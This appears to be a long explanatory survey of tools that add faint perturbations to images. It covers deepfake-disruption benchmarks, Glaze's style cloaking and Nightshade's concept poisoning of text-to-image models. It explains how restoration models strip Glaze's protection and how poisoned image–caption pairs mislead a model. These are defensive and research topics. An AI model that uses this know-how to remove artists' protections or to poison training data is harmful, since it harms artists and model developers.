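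Baek and colleagues conclude that making a defence more robust inevitably makes it less disruptive. The loss was large on StarGAN, where DF-RAP caused an output error of 0.27 on unprocessed pictures, a fifth of PGD's 1.37. After compression at quality 70, DF-RAP still caused an error of 0.11, while PGD caused only 0.002. The loss was much smaller on SimSwap, where Disrupting's identity ratio was about an eighth lower than PGD's and compression did not reduce it. That loss looks worth accepting for anyone who plans to post the picture.

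The benchmark also sums up robustness in a single ratio. It divides a defence's effect after processing by its effect before, caps the result at 1, and averages over all kinds of processing and all four measures. These averages overstate robustness. PGD scores 0.70 on StarGAN, although compression at quality 70 removed more than 99% of the output error PGD caused there. The average includes blur and noise too faint to change anything, and it includes BRISQUE, which is above zero even for some undamaged pictures. A defence with no effect can also score highly, because processing has nothing to remove. Anti-Forgery scores 1.00 on DiffFace, where its identity ratio was 0.04 before processing.

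Processing hardly affected SCOL and NullSwap, but they change the photo more than the other five defences do, so the comparison is not between equally discreet methods. Judging from the reported image quality, a typical pixel differs from the original by roughly 30 levels out of 255 with SCOL, 8 with NullSwap and 4 with PGD on SimSwap. A change of 30 levels is plainly visible, and few people would post a portrait altered that much. A perturbation does not have to be visible to work in the easiest setting, where the defender has full access to the editor. In that setting, Li, Xue and colleagues disrupted every attribute edit in their 2025 paper while keeping the typical change below 3 levels.

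### Generators the defence has never seen

To measure transfer, Baek and colleagues computed perturbations on one generator and tried them on others. For PGD, the output error almost vanished:

| Target generator | PGD computed on the target | PGD computed on SimSwap | CMUA, computed on SimSwap and DiffAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 1.3715 | 0.0515 | 0.0562 |
| StyleCLIP | 5.4086 | 0.0061 | 0.0122 |
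| pSp-mix | 0.5427 | 0.0035 | 0.0062 |
| BlendFace | 0.0591 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

In their summary for general readers, Baek and colleagues compare such a defence to a student who does well on practice problems but badly in the exam. The perturbation exploits peculiarities of the generator used to create it, which other generators do not share.

The benchmark measures transfer as a ratio: the effect of a perturbation computed on a different generator, divided by the effect of one computed on the target itself. Measured by output error, the ratio for the SimSwap perturbation was about 4% on StarGAN and 0.1% on StyleCLIP. The combined ratios for PGD, averaged over all measures and pairs of generators, are mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. BRISQUE inflates these ratios as it does the robustness scores, so a reader who saw only the combined figures could easily believe that a third or half of the protection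 carries over.

CMUA, in the last column, is an ensemble method that computes perturbations on several generators and merges them into one, which is meant to work on other generators too. It was much weaker than PGD on the two generators used to compute the perturbation, with an output error 82% lower on DiffAE and 74% lower on SimSwap. It doubled the error on StyleCLIP, from 0.0061 to 0.0122, but this is still far below the 0.05 that Ruiz and colleagues required. Its identity ratio on BlendFace was 0.007, against 0.38 for PGD with full access.

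A perturbation made with an ensemble of two generators transfers slightly better than one made with a single generator, but most unseen generators still work almost normally. This is weaker support than Baek and colleagues suggest when they write that ensembles effectively mitigate the drop in protection against unseen generators, with the loss against known ones as the trade-off. A larger and more varied ensemble might do better, but they did not test one.

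LEAT, another ensemble, builds on Latent Attack and lost very little effectiveness on the generators used to develop it. It is hard to tell whether it also works on unseen generators, because seven of its eight published results on them match CMUA's to the fourth decimal place, which looks like an error in the table.

### Why diffusion weakens changes to pixels

The four defences designed to spoil the finished picture (PGD, Disrupting, DF-RAP and Anti-Forgery) barely affected the two diffusion face swappers, DiffSwap and DiffFace. None had an identity ratio above 0.06 on either, even with full access.

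To find out why, Baek and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps in DiffAE and measured the output error PGD caused. It was 0.1200 with 10 steps, 0.0376 with 20, 0.0224 with 50 and 0.0193 with 200. Their explanation is that each denoising step removes a little more of the perturbation. The denoiser moves the picture towards the kind of image it saw in training, and a faint pattern that no ordinary photo contains resembles the noise it learned to remove.

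The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one defence and one generator. More than two thirds of the fall came between 10 and 20 steps. Some damage also remained, since LPIPS, the measure closer to human perception, fell by only about a third between 10 and 200 steps. Long chains of steps also make it harder to calculate which way to change each pixel, and the test cannot show whether the denoiser removed the perturbation or the perturbation was weak from the start.

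Defences aimed at identity worked better. On DiffFace, Latent Attack had a ratio of 0.69, NullSwap 0.56 and SCOL 0.41. A diffusion face swapper uses the identity in the source photo to guide the denoising. If the identity features are wrong at the start, every further step moves the picture towards the wrong face, so adding steps doesn't help the person misusing the photo. The gain was smaller on DiffSwap, where the same three defences had ratios between 0.11 and 0.27.

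Latent Attack was again fragile, with compression at quality 70 reducing its ratio on DiffFace from 0.69 to 0.09, while NullSwap's stayed at about 0.57. NullSwap never had access to any of the eight generators, so its result reflects both an unfamiliar generator and a compressed file, two of the obstacles an ordinary user would face at once when posting a photo. Baek and colleagues measured compression and transfer only separately for the five white-box defences.

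### Thirty ways to process a picture

The benchmark covers JPEG compression, blur and two kinds of noise. Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping*, studied 30 transformations in six groups, which also included cropping, mirroring and colour changes. They computed each perturbation against SimSwap while applying just one transformation, to prepare it for that change, then tested it against all 30 on 1,000 pairs of faces. They report the similarity between the swapped face and the protected person, where a lower number means better protection. Without protection, it was about 0.52.

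Perturbations rehearsed with noise held up against noise, with similarities of 0.27 to 0.32, but against blur they scored 0.52 to 0.53, the same as no protection. Rehearsal with one common kind of blur carried over much better, with similarities of 0.24 to 0.38 across blur, noise and colour changes. Cropping, mirroring and JPEG compression were hard to resist unless the rehearsal had included them. The benchmark did not test mirroring, which is a worrying gap because mirroring a portrait is easy and often goes unnoticed.

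The usual remedy is to rehearse with transformations picked at random, each with the same chance. Yao and colleagues replaced the equal chances with a small network that learns which transformations are worth rehearsing for a given photo. Average similarities on photos that the network had not seen in training were:

| Method | Unprocessed | Average over the 30 transformations |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.534 | 0.482 |
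| PGD | 0.192 | 0.360 |
| DF-RAP | 0.284 | 0.375 |
| Random rehearsal | 0.304 | 0.322 |
| Learned rehearsal | 0.181 | 0.238 |

Random rehearsal did better than PGD on processed pictures and much worse on untouched ones, which is the trade-off the benchmark describes. Learned rehearsal beat PGD on both. So the trade-off is avoidable, at least on this generator, and random rehearsal's worse performance on untouched pictures comes partly from rehearsing the wrong things.

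However, the network was trained on the same 30 transformations that the researchers tested. In a harder experiment, they used blur and stylistic changes for rehearsal, then tested on colour changes and compression. The learned method was still best on processed pictures, at 0.280, but did worse than PGD on unprocessed ones, scoring 0.226 against PGD's 0.191. On the unfamiliar transformations, random rehearsal did worse than no rehearsal, at 0.364 against 0.335, so preparing for the wrong kind of processing can weaken an image's protection.

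All of these results are white-box. Yao and colleagues name a diffusion face swapper as a second target, but report separate results only for SimSwap.

### AEGIS and the claim of better transfer

AEGIS, which Li and colleagues published in April 2026, is designed to avoid another weakness of pixel-level methods. These methods cap the change to every pixel at the same limit. Changing a few pixels beyond this limit could disrupt the generator far more, while the changes to other pixels add noise that has little effect.

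AEGIS sets no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change. It adds noise to the portrait, then removes it in ten steps with an existing diffusion model. After each step, it adjusts the partly denoised image in the direction that would most disrupt the face editor or swapper, and the next step blends that adjustment into plausible facial detail. It has to repeat the adjustment because denoising tends to erase it. In a further stage, it compares two directions of change, one that harms the generator's output and one that keeps the portrait true to the original. Where they conflict, it removes from each the part that works against the other.

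With full access, AEGIS stopped 99% to 100% of SimSwap's face swaps on three collections of photos. Against the attribute editor AttGAN, however, it succeeded on 77% of one collection, while the 2020 method of Ruiz and colleagues succeeded on 89%. Against StarGAN, another attribute editor, a blur-resistant version of that method matched AEGIS on average across many strengths of compression, blur and shrinking.

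When AEGIS could only query the model and compare its outputs, it stopped 72% of SimSwap's swaps and every attempt by Arc2Face, a diffusion model that generates new portraits of a given person. The Arc2Face result is the paper's best evidence that AEGIS works against diffusion models. However, AEGIS queried Arc2Face while computing the protection, so the result doesn't show that the protection transfers to models it hasn't queried. The queries take time, and Li and colleagues recommend the method for preparing photos in advance, not for instant uploads.

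For transfer proper, they computed perturbations on one of three GAN editors and tested them on the other two. They compared AEGIS with Venom, which trains its perturbations on a surrogate editor, and RUIP, which trains a GAN to produce protected faces. The figures are the shares of pictures on which the defence succeeded:

| Computed on | Tested on | AEGIS | Venom | RUIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | FPGAN | 30.0% | 91.6% | 0% |
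| StarGAN | AttentionGAN | 28.0% | 70.0% | 46.0% |
| FPGAN | StarGAN | 86.4% | 99.2% | 0% |
| FPGAN | AttentionGAN | 50.4% | 59.6% | 24.0% |
| AttentionGAN | StarGAN | 70.4% | 43.2% | 0% |
| AttentionGAN | FPGAN | 51.6% | 18.4% | 0% |

Li and colleagues describe this as strong cross-model transfer, with a minor exception when StarGAN is the source. But in their table Venom, a method from 2021, won four of the six comparisons and averaged 64%, against 53% for AEGIS. They also write that AEGIS beat RUIP on every path, although RUIP did better from StarGAN to AttentionGAN. RUIP's figures may be unreliable, because a companion table lists complete success on AttentionGAN with an average output error of 0.000, even though success requires an error above 0.05.

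AEGIS has one clear advantage over Venom, which is that it makes the person harder to recognise. When the researchers tested both directly on StarGAN, the similarity between the person and the edited face was 0.11 with AEGIS and 0.72 with Venom. Venom spoiled the edits but left the person recognisable, which may be little help to someone shown in a humiliating fake. AEGIS also transfers between generators, protecting more than a quarter of the pictures even in its worst result. But the tests cover only attribute editing by GANs, so they don't show whether a perturbation made on one face swapper works on another, or whether one made on a GAN works on a diffusion model.

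### What the benchmark did not test

The benchmark includes neither AEGIS nor learned rehearsal, so the evidence that they outperform the seven defences comes from their developers' own experiments. It also leaves out defences that attack a different part of the process. One of these, *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024), perturbs photos so that automatic face detectors fail. Many deepfake tools first use such a detector to find and crop the face, and a bad crop spoils the later steps. The perturbations target layers of the few standard networks on which most face detectors are built, which should help them work on different detectors. The paper reports results on five detectors and eleven deepfake models. The method does not protect against tools that work without an automatic detector.

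Baek and colleagues also tested the defences only against incidental processing, not against deliberate attempts to remove the protection. Such attempts later settled much of the argument over PhotoGuard. The benchmark does not cover fine-tuning either.

The test pictures were also small, at 256 by 256 pixels. A phone photo has well over a hundred times as many pixels. More pixels could strengthen the perturbation's combined effect, but they could also weaken the defence, because a generator that shrinks the photo first averages away much of the perturbation. The benchmark cannot show which effect is larger.

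All eight generators are research models with public code, several of them from 2018 to 2021. None is a current commercial editor that follows written instructions. The most encouraging results in the benchmark are NullSwap's on generators that were not used to develop it. Expecting similar results on a commercial editor assumes that the editor processes faces much as these face swappers do, and an editor that works from the whole picture may not.

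## Glaze: hiding an artist's style from image models

Glaze is a free tool from the University of Chicago lab that made Fawkes. It alters pictures of artwork so that an image model fine-tuned on them learns the wrong style. In 2022, the Belgian fantasy illustrator Kim Van Deun asked the lab whether Fawkes could protect her art. It could not, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* (2025), but she told the researchers about an online meeting where artists would discuss generative AI. There, the illustrator Greg Rutkowski described searching for his name and finding AI-generated copies of his work. Ben Zhao, who leads the lab, offered to help, and the lab released Glaze in March 2023.

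Such copies often come from fine-tuning a model on a few dozen of an artist's pictures, each paired with a short description that includes the artist's name. The training links the name to certain colours, lines and brushwork, so the model can then draw any subject in that style. In *Glaze*, Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) showed artists imitations based on unprotected pictures. Of these artists, 77% called the imitation successful or very successful, and fewer than 5% called it unsuccessful.

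### Changing the style and leaving the subject alone

Fawkes and LowKey worked poorly on art, even with highly visible changes. A face recogniser's features mainly describe identity, but an image generator's encoder must keep enough information to rebuild the whole picture, including its objects, layout, colours and style. A perturbation that alters all of these features at once reaches its visibility limit before it alters any of them much. Most of these alterations don't protect the artist, who loses little if a model learns to draw the same mountains in another style.

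Glaze therefore focuses on the features that carry style. Nobody knows how to identify these features directly, because style has no mathematical definition. Shan, Cryan and colleagues suggest that impressionism probably depends more on colour and cubism more on shape. To find the features, they compare two versions of the same picture that differ only in style.

Glaze starts by choosing a target style. In the original experiments it had 1,119 candidates, each based on a known artist or genre. For each candidate, the software averages the features of a few example pictures and measures how far that average is from the average for the user's own work. It discards the nearer half of the candidates and the farthest quarter, then picks one of the rest at random. A target that is too close would be useless, because if a model learned an impressionist's style as Fauvism, for example, most viewers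 might not see any difference in the imitations.

A second model then repaints the picture in the target style. A charcoal portrait might become an oil painting of the same face in the same pose. The software uses this version only as a target, and the artist never publishes it.

The last step is to search for a perturbation d that makes the original look like the repainted version to the encoder:

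minimise D(E(x + d), E(r)), while V(d) ≤ p

Here x is the original picture and r is the repainted one. E is the encoder, which turns a picture into features, and D is the distance between two sets of features. V uses LPIPS to measure how visible the change d is, and p is the limit. The software enforces the limit by adding a penalty to the distance whenever V(d) exceeds p. Like Fawkes, Glaze pulls the features towards a chosen target.

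A toy example shows why this concentrates the change on style. Suppose the encoder describes a picture with four numbers, two for the subject and two for the style. The original is (8, 3, 2, 5) and the repainted version is (8, 3, 9, 1). The squared distance between them is 7² + 4² = 65, all of it from the style numbers. Changing the subject numbers would only increase the distance, so the search changes only the style numbers. If it can reach (8, 3, 5, 3) within the visibility limit, the distance falls to 4² + 2² = 20. Real features do not separate this neatly, and repainting a picture usually changes a little of its content too.

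Glaze can work even when its perturbation shifts an image only part of the way to the target style, because an image generator can produce anything between two styles. A partial shift still shows in the picture, for example as thick Van Gogh brushstrokes in a realistic portrait. A face recogniser, by contrast, returns either the right name or a wrong one, so a weakened perturbation may have no effect on its answer. Shan, Cryan and colleagues use this difference to explain why Glaze withstood a version of the retraining that had defeated Fawkes and LowKey. Retraining made the model less sensitive to Glaze, but it also damaged the images the model produced.

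### The 2023 survey of artists

Shan, Cryan and colleagues relied mainly on artists to judge whether Glaze worked. Their first survey had 1,156 participants, 151 of whom also took a longer one. Four working artists supplied 26 to 34 unpublished pictures each. The researchers added work by historical painters and fine-tuned models on protected and unprotected pictures. Participants saw four originals beside four imitations and rated how well the protection had worked on a five-point scale. The table gives the share who chose "successful" or "very successful".

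| Model and artists imitated | Without Glaze | With Glaze |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, current artists | 4.6% | 94.3% |
| Stable Diffusion, historical artists | 4.2% | 93.3% |
| DALL·E-mega, current artists | 31.9% | 97.4% |
| DALL·E-mega, historical artists | 29.8% | 96.8% |

DALL·E-mega was a weaker open model that often failed to imitate a style even from unprotected pictures.

These results are for a visibility limit of 0.05. More than 92% of artists said they would post pictures altered that much in place of the originals. At a limit of 0.2, the changes were plainly visible and the protection rating was only about three points higher, but almost a third of artists were still willing to post the pictures. Artists commented that losing their style would be much worse than some loss of image quality. Many already posted low-resolution copies or added visible watermarks.

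Glaze also did well in harder tests. The rating stayed above 90% when the imitator's model used a different encoder from the one Glaze had targeted, and above 92% on a commercial imitation service whose methods the researchers did not know. When Glaze had altered only a quarter of the pictures in the training set, the rating was 87.2%. Fawkes was far more sensitive to unprotected pictures. The rating stayed above 85% after attempts to weaken Glaze by adding noise to the pictures or compressing them, and then repairing the imitations.

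Two features of the survey probably made Glaze look more effective than it was. Participants counted a poor-quality imitation as a success for Glaze, so a removal attempt that damaged the picture counted as a failure. They also had a stake in the answer, since 97% expected AI imitation to reduce some artists' job security. Neither could explain a rise from 5% to 94%. More seriously, the researchers tested Glaze mostly with their own fine-tuning program, but real imitators can use any program.

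### Ten artists and a different fine-tuning program

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, with a standard public program. Mist also targets the encoder, while Anti-DreamBooth targets the denoiser and was designed to protect photos of people. Two of the researchers, Carlini and Tramèr, had also worked on the paper that found the protection from Fawkes and LowKey would not last.

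They chose five historical and five contemporary artists with varied styles and protected 18 pictures by each. For every artist, they fine-tuned one copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the protected pictures and another on the unprotected originals. Both copies then drew the same ten subjects. Five judges compared each pair of results, some choosing the picture that looked better and others the one that matched the artist's style more closely. The researchers averaged the two sets of answers. For one artist and one question, the success rate of an imitation method is:

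success rate = votes for the imitation from protected art / (10 subjects × 5 judges)

A rate of 50% therefore means that protection made no difference, because judges split their votes about evenly between two equally good pictures. If protection always spoils the imitation, the rate is close to 0%. A rate of 42%, or 21 votes out of 50, means that forgeries from protected art were almost as good as forgeries from unprotected art. It does not mean that 42% of forgeries succeeded, because the forgeries from unprotected art may themselves be good or bad.

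Imitations from Glaze-protected pictures won 30% of comparisons with imitations from unprotected pictures when no one tried to remove the perturbation. A protected version should win only if imitation from protected art succeeds or imitation from unprotected art fails. In the 2023 survey, these happened in about 6% and 4% of cases, which would put the win rate at 10% at most. Hönig and colleagues attribute the difference to small variations between the two fine-tuning programs. Some of it may also come from the judges, because people without art training might miss flaws that an artist would notice.

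The researchers then tried four ways of weakening the perturbations. The best was a form of image restoration, which had a median success rate above 40% against each of the three tools. It succeeded on average 42.2% of the time for the historical artists and 43.5% for the contemporary ones. This comparison answered an objection from Glaze's developers, who had argued that IMPRESS, a removal method from 2023, did little to remove the protection for artists whose work was not already in the model's original training data. With five artists in each group, the 1.3-point gap could easily be chance, but there is no sign that lesser-known artists were safer.

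Hönig and colleagues also report a "best-of-4" result, which takes the most successful of the four methods for each picture. It matched or beat imitation from unprotected art for most artists, partly because it had four chances to win. If four independent attempts each had a 30% chance of winning a comparison, at least one would win 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time. A real imitator can make several attempts and keep the best, but could do the same with unprotected art, so the single best method is a fairer comparison. It won a little over 40% of the time, which is close to but below 50%, so Glaze may still have had a small effect.

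The judges were paid online workers because most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study exposing weaknesses in protective tools. Hönig and colleagues reply that ordinary viewers matter too, since they are potential customers. Ten artists are also too few to show which styles are most at risk. Restoration worked worst for artists whom the model imitated badly even from unprotected pictures. The study used Stable Diffusion 2.1, which dates from December 2022 but was also the main model in Glaze's own evaluation.

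### Why restoring a picture weakens the perturbation

Image restoration models turn damaged or low-resolution pictures into clean, sharp ones. They learn from many ordinary pictures what fine detail usually looks like, then replace the detail in a new picture with what they predict should be there. A protective perturbation consists largely of fine detail that ordinary pictures do not contain, so these models tend to remove it. They can do this without information about which tool produced the perturbation or how.

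Simple compression is much less effective because it removes detail without replacing it convincingly. A model fine-tuned on compressed pictures learns to reproduce the damage. Shan, Cryan and colleagues had tested a method that combined compression with a restoration model, and Glaze withstood it. Hönig and colleagues found that the restoration model was exaggerating the marks left by compression, and that a small change to the method avoided this. Everything the modified method needed existed before Glaze came out, so Glaze was vulnerable to it from the day of its release, whereas Fawkes lost much of its protection when newer recognisers appeared.

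Restoring the image also removes some of the style the imitator wants to learn, and the loss grows as more of the perturbation is removed. Zhao's team, the Glaze Project, compares the process to firing many small pellets at a picture and asking a model to fill the holes. The filling replaces the artist's pixels along with the perturbation. In a heavily textured painting, those pixels contain brushwork that is part of the style, and the model may reconstruct it incorrectly.

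A model can fill in a missing patch of flat colour with little error, because if the surrounding pixels are all the same blue, the patch is probably that blue. Cartoons and anime therefore lose their protection with little damage to the style. They are also harder to protect discreetly, because a faint pattern shows up more on a smooth background than among brushstrokes. Popular styles of this kind are also often well represented in the base model's training data, and a model that has already learned a style needs to learn less from the protected pictures.

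### Is imperfect protection worse than none?

Hönig and colleagues told the Glaze Project about their results before publication. The project confirmed that restoration had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, and released version 2.1 with changes meant to resist it. The two groups still disagree about whether such tools help artists.

The critics mainly argue that an artist who trusts Glaze may publish pictures she would otherwise have kept private, and could end up worse off than if she had been more careful without it. They also repeat the objection to Fawkes that a new version cannot protect pictures others have already downloaded.

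The Glaze Project replies that no security tool is perfect, and that antivirus programs, firewalls and spam filters are useful without any guarantee against future attacks. Artists are losing work to imitation now, so a tool that eventually fails can do a lot of good before then. The team expects artists to install updates and protect their pictures again as needed. It also says the critics underestimate how resilient artists are and how much effort they will make to protect their work.

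The critics claim that a tool may leave artists worse off if it makes them less cautious. The Glaze Project describes this as the broader claim that imperfect protection is worse than none. Whether a tool leaves artists worse off depends on how much more they publish. Suppose Glaze stops 30% of imitation attempts and every extra picture online adds equally to the risk. An artist would have to post about 43% more pictures to cancel out the benefit, because 1.43 × 0.7 is about 1.

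Publishing another picture adds less risk once an imitator has enough to copy the artist's style. Hönig and colleagues needed only 18 pictures per artist, so someone with 200 unprotected pictures online gives an imitator little by adding another 100. A student who has published nothing in her current style gives away far more with her first twenty. False assurance is therefore a serious danger mainly for artists who would otherwise publish very little.

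Many artists cannot keep their work offline without risking their careers. In the 2023 survey, more than 95% posted their work online. About half of those expected to remove some of it or post less because of AI, and 55% of that group thought doing so would significantly affect their careers. The rest of those who posted online were apparently going to continue as before. They are choosing between posting a protected picture and an unprotected one, and the argument about false assurance is no reason to choose the unprotected one. Neither side has measured whether Glaze users publish more, so the critics' main claim about behaviour is untested.

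The critics' argument is stronger for pictures that are already published. An antivirus update protects the same computer as the previous version did, because the owner still has the computer. An artist who protects a published picture again can replace the copy in an online portfolio, but not the copies in scraped collections or web archives. The comparison with antivirus software therefore holds only for work that an artist has yet to publish.

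For some artists, that future work matters more. In the survey, over 81% said that their style had changed during their careers, and half of those were less worried about theft of their older styles. Over 40% of those with work online expected to add more than a quarter of their existing total each year. If an artist's style is changing quickly, a model trained on her old pictures may not be able to imitate her new work. But an established painter's mature style may already be on display in hundreds of unprotected works, and Shan, Cryan and colleagues acknowledge that Glaze cannot protect such artists from models trained on their older art.

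The critics' own data shows that Glaze probably did give casual imitators worse results. When an imitator made no attempt to remove the perturbation, judges preferred the imitation from unprotected art 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if Glaze had done nothing. However, a slightly worse imitation may still be good enough to take a commission. The restoration methods also need little skill, so the benefit depends on how many imitators use them, which neither side has counted.

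It remains unclear how well version 2.1 resists the attack. The Glaze Project first tested it against the team's own reconstruction of the attack, which produced poorer images than the critics' program. After adding results from that program, the team still reported stronger protection than in earlier versions, but said the effect varied considerably between styles and artists. It supported this with sample pictures but gave no new success rates to compare with those from 2023.

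The charge of false assurance depends partly on how the developers describe Glaze. The Glaze Project says clearly on its website that Glaze is not a permanent solution, and it lists known attacks. On the same page, it says that screenshots, resizing, compression, smoothing and added noise do not break Glaze. That may be true of each step alone, but an artist could reasonably conclude that ordinary image processing is no threat, and the critics' method consisted of ordinary image processing.

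### What protection costs an artist

Glaze is free, but it can make artists' work look worse. One artist who tried it in three ways on a character drawing wrote in *My Issues with Glaze* (2024) that the changes were obvious or ruined the picture. This is one person's experience, but it fits the developers' warning about flat colours and smooth backgrounds. Some of the early damage came from a bug in version 1.1 that made the marks much more visible. The developers fixed it in February 2024, according to release notes copied in Softpedia's *Glaze Changelog* (2024).

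According to the April 2024 release notes, Glaze 2.0 makes less noticeable changes to images, but Hönig and colleagues found its changes more visible than those of version 1.1.1 and no better at resisting restoration. They tested it on one artist at the highest protection setting, so its changes may still be less visible than the older version's for other styles or at lower settings.

Computing time is a larger burden for anyone with an old computer. The first version took an average of 1.2 minutes per picture on a fast graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an ordinary processor. Protecting a portfolio of 200 pictures would therefore take 4 hours on the card and about 24 hours on the processor, and the developers advise repeating the job after a major update. Zhao told VentureBeat that version 2 cut the time from 4 minutes to 2 on some older cards and from 50 seconds to 30 on others. The artist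 Zakuga, who runs each picture through both Glaze and Nightshade, told Scientific American that a single image can take hours.

Artists without a suitable computer can use WebGlaze, a free online version. They have to upload the unprotected original to a University of Chicago server, which deletes it after returning the protected copy. The Glaze Project limits how many pictures each person can process per day and per week. It admits only invited artists who do not use generative AI, and the team checks applicants by hand. After Meta announced plans to train AI on its users' data, demand rose so sharply that some artists waited weeks or months for access, The Decoder reported.

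An artist still cannot tell whether her pictures are protected. WebGlaze once had an automatic check that used CLIP to estimate whether the perturbation was strong enough. The developers removed it after finding that it measured how much of the target style appeared in an imitation, but not how much of the artist's own style remained. An imitation could pass because it looked half like a Van Gogh, even if her style was still recognisable. WebGlaze now recommends a strength based on the broad type of art, without testing the picture itself.

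An artist could check whether Glaze protects her pictures by fine-tuning a model on them. Few artists have the equipment or skill to do this, and the result would apply only to that model and fine-tuning program. Independent researchers also have difficulty testing Glaze, because its developers keep the code secret to make attacks harder. Hönig and colleagues had to test the finished application without seeing how it worked. Secrecy may slow some attackers, but it didn't hinder the restoration method, because that method doesn't require knowledge of the code.

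### Versions and use in late 2026

The current version is Glaze 2.2 for Windows. The Glaze Project's home page, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, announces support for newer NVIDIA graphics cards and mentions no change to the protection. The last update it describes as a response to an attack is 2.1, from 2024. Researchers have since published LightShed, which detects and removes the perturbations of both Glaze and Nightshade, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025).

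Demand has grown despite the published attacks. Artists had downloaded Glaze more than 740,000 times by June 2023 and 2.3 million times by March 2024. University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* reports that Zhao said in a talk that it reached five million downloads in 21 months, and puts the later total at almost seven million. Newer figures count Glaze and Nightshade together. They had almost nine million downloads by June 2025, and a speaker biography, LightBox Expo's *Ben Y. Zhao*, now gives more than 13 million across 170 countries. Glaze certainly has fewer users than downloads, because one artist may download every new version on more than one computer. The project remains active, and Zhao was due to speak in September 2026 about the lessons of running it, at an event listed as IEEE's *Protecting Human Creators from Generative AI*.

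Imitators' methods have changed more than Glaze has. In 2024, Zhao told VentureBeat that Glaze focused on Stable Diffusion because closed models such as DALL·E 3 or Gemini offered no easy way to imitate an artist. Direct editing has since weakened that reasoning. Glaze held up in initial tests against one early method that worked from a single image, but Shan, Cryan and colleagues ran those tests in 2023, on a much older generation of models.

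## Nightshade: spoiling the training data of those who scrape

Nightshade is a free program from the University of Chicago lab that made Fawkes and Glaze. Like them, it adds a faint perturbation to a picture, but it is meant to damage the models of companies that train on scraped images. An artist can get some protection for her style from Glaze even if nobody else uses it. Nightshade achieves almost nothing unless many people poison pictures of the same things, because a few bad pictures make no difference to a model trained on hundreds of millions.

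After the lab released Nightshade in January 2024, people downloaded it more than 250,000 times in five days, according to The Week's *Nightshade*.

### Turning dogs into cats

Data poisoning means adding harmful examples to the data that someone else will train a model on. Earlier attacks typically needed to poison almost 20% of the training set, which is impossible with billions of scraped images. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) observed in *Nightshade* that only a few thousand of those images may show any one concept, such as a particular animal or a style of painting. They therefore attacked one concept at a time, a method known as concept poisoning.

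Suppose the aim is to make a model draw cats when users ask for dogs. Nightshade starts with an ordinary photo of a dog and uses an image generator to make a typical picture of a cat. It then looks for a perturbation that moves the dog photo's features towards the cat's:

minimise D(F(x + d), F(a)), while V(d) ≤ p

Here x is the dog photo, a is the cat picture and F turns a picture into features. The rest of the formula is the same as Glaze's, but the target shows a different subject, while Glaze's target shows the same subject in another style.

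The owner posts the altered photo with the caption "dog". Anyone who checks it sees a dog with a correct caption. But during training, the model receives the word "dog" paired with features close to a cat's. With enough such examples, it learns to associate "dog" with cats.

The poisoned pictures have to push the model in the same direction. If 100 pictures each push it one unit towards "cat", the combined push is 100, but if each pushes in a random direction, the combined push is typically only about 10. The University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide* therefore says that the program should change every picture of a concept in the same way, for example by making all cars look like cows to a model. The program guesses each picture's main subject, and the user corrects the guess if necessary. The guide also recommends putting the chosen word in a caption or near the picture, since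 the poison only works if the scraper collects the two together.

### How many pictures it took in 2023

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on four models, using 50, 100 or 200 poisoned pictures of a concept. Fewer than 100 were enough to control what SDXL, then the newest version of Stable Diffusion, produced for a prompt. TheBlaze's *Data poisoning tool allows artists to corrupt AI models* describes an early demonstration in which the model drew dogs with too many limbs after 50 poisoned pictures and dogs that resembled cats after 300.

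The damage also spread to related words. For example, poisoning "dog" spoiled pictures of puppies and wolves. When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts in one model, its pictures became worse even for prompts about other subjects.

These numbers overstate how well Nightshade would work against a company training a large model from scratch. The researchers trained only one of the four models from scratch, and it was small. The others were existing models that they trained further on 100,000 new pictures, so the poison had few clean pictures of the same concept to compete with. They estimate that poisoned pictures must equal about 2% of the clean pictures of a concept, which is a more useful figure for larger models. For a concept with 5,000 clean pictures, that is 100 poisoned ones, which ten people could supply by posting ten each. A concept with 500,000 would need 10,000, or a thousand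 people posting ten each. In practice it would take more people, since a scraper will miss some of their pictures.

Zhao said in 2023 that it would be difficult to do real damage to larger models trained on billions of samples, according to TheBlaze. He was responding to concerns that vandals might misuse Nightshade, but artists who use it as intended face the same difficulty.

### Making a licence the cheaper option

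Nightshade's makers present its goal as giving companies a reason to respect a refusal, not as causing damage. In the University of Chicago podcast episode *Fighting Back Against AI Piracy*, Zhao calls opt-out lists a "mirage of consent", because companies can ignore them and nobody can prove that a model was trained on a given picture. In a statement quoted in *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines* (2024), the researchers say Nightshade puts "a small incremental price" on each picture scraped without permission, so that paying the creators for a licence becomes a realistic alternative. Zhao compared this to putting hot sauce in a packed lunch that colleagues keep stealing.

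An invented example shows what must be true for the argument to work. A company wants 100 million pictures, which it can license for one cent each or scrape for a tenth of a cent each. If poison spoils the model, the company loses $600,000 on another training run and $1.4 million from the delay, or $2 million in total. The training figure is roughly what Shan and colleagues say the first Stable Diffusion cost to train. The assumed chance of this loss is 50% without a filter and 1% with one, and the filter costs $2 per hour of computing.

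| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| License the pictures | $1,000,000 |
| Scrape, with no poison online | $100,000 |
| Scrape poisoned pictures without a filter | $1,100,000 |
| Scrape and filter, at 5 seconds per picture | about $398,000 |
| Scrape and filter, at 0.1 seconds per picture | about $126,000 |

Poisoning makes the licence slightly cheaper than unfiltered scraping, but this depends heavily on the cost of the delay. If the company lost only the $600,000 training run, scraping would cost an expected $400,000 and would still be cheaper than the licence. A filter removes most of the deterrent. With the fast filter, the licence would have to cost less than about 0.13 cents per picture to compete.

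Shan and colleagues anticipated filters and gave two answers. The first was that a detector would have to be very fast, because spending more than a few seconds on each of hundreds of millions of images would be very expensive. The slow filter in the example costs about $278,000 to run, which is still much less than the licence.

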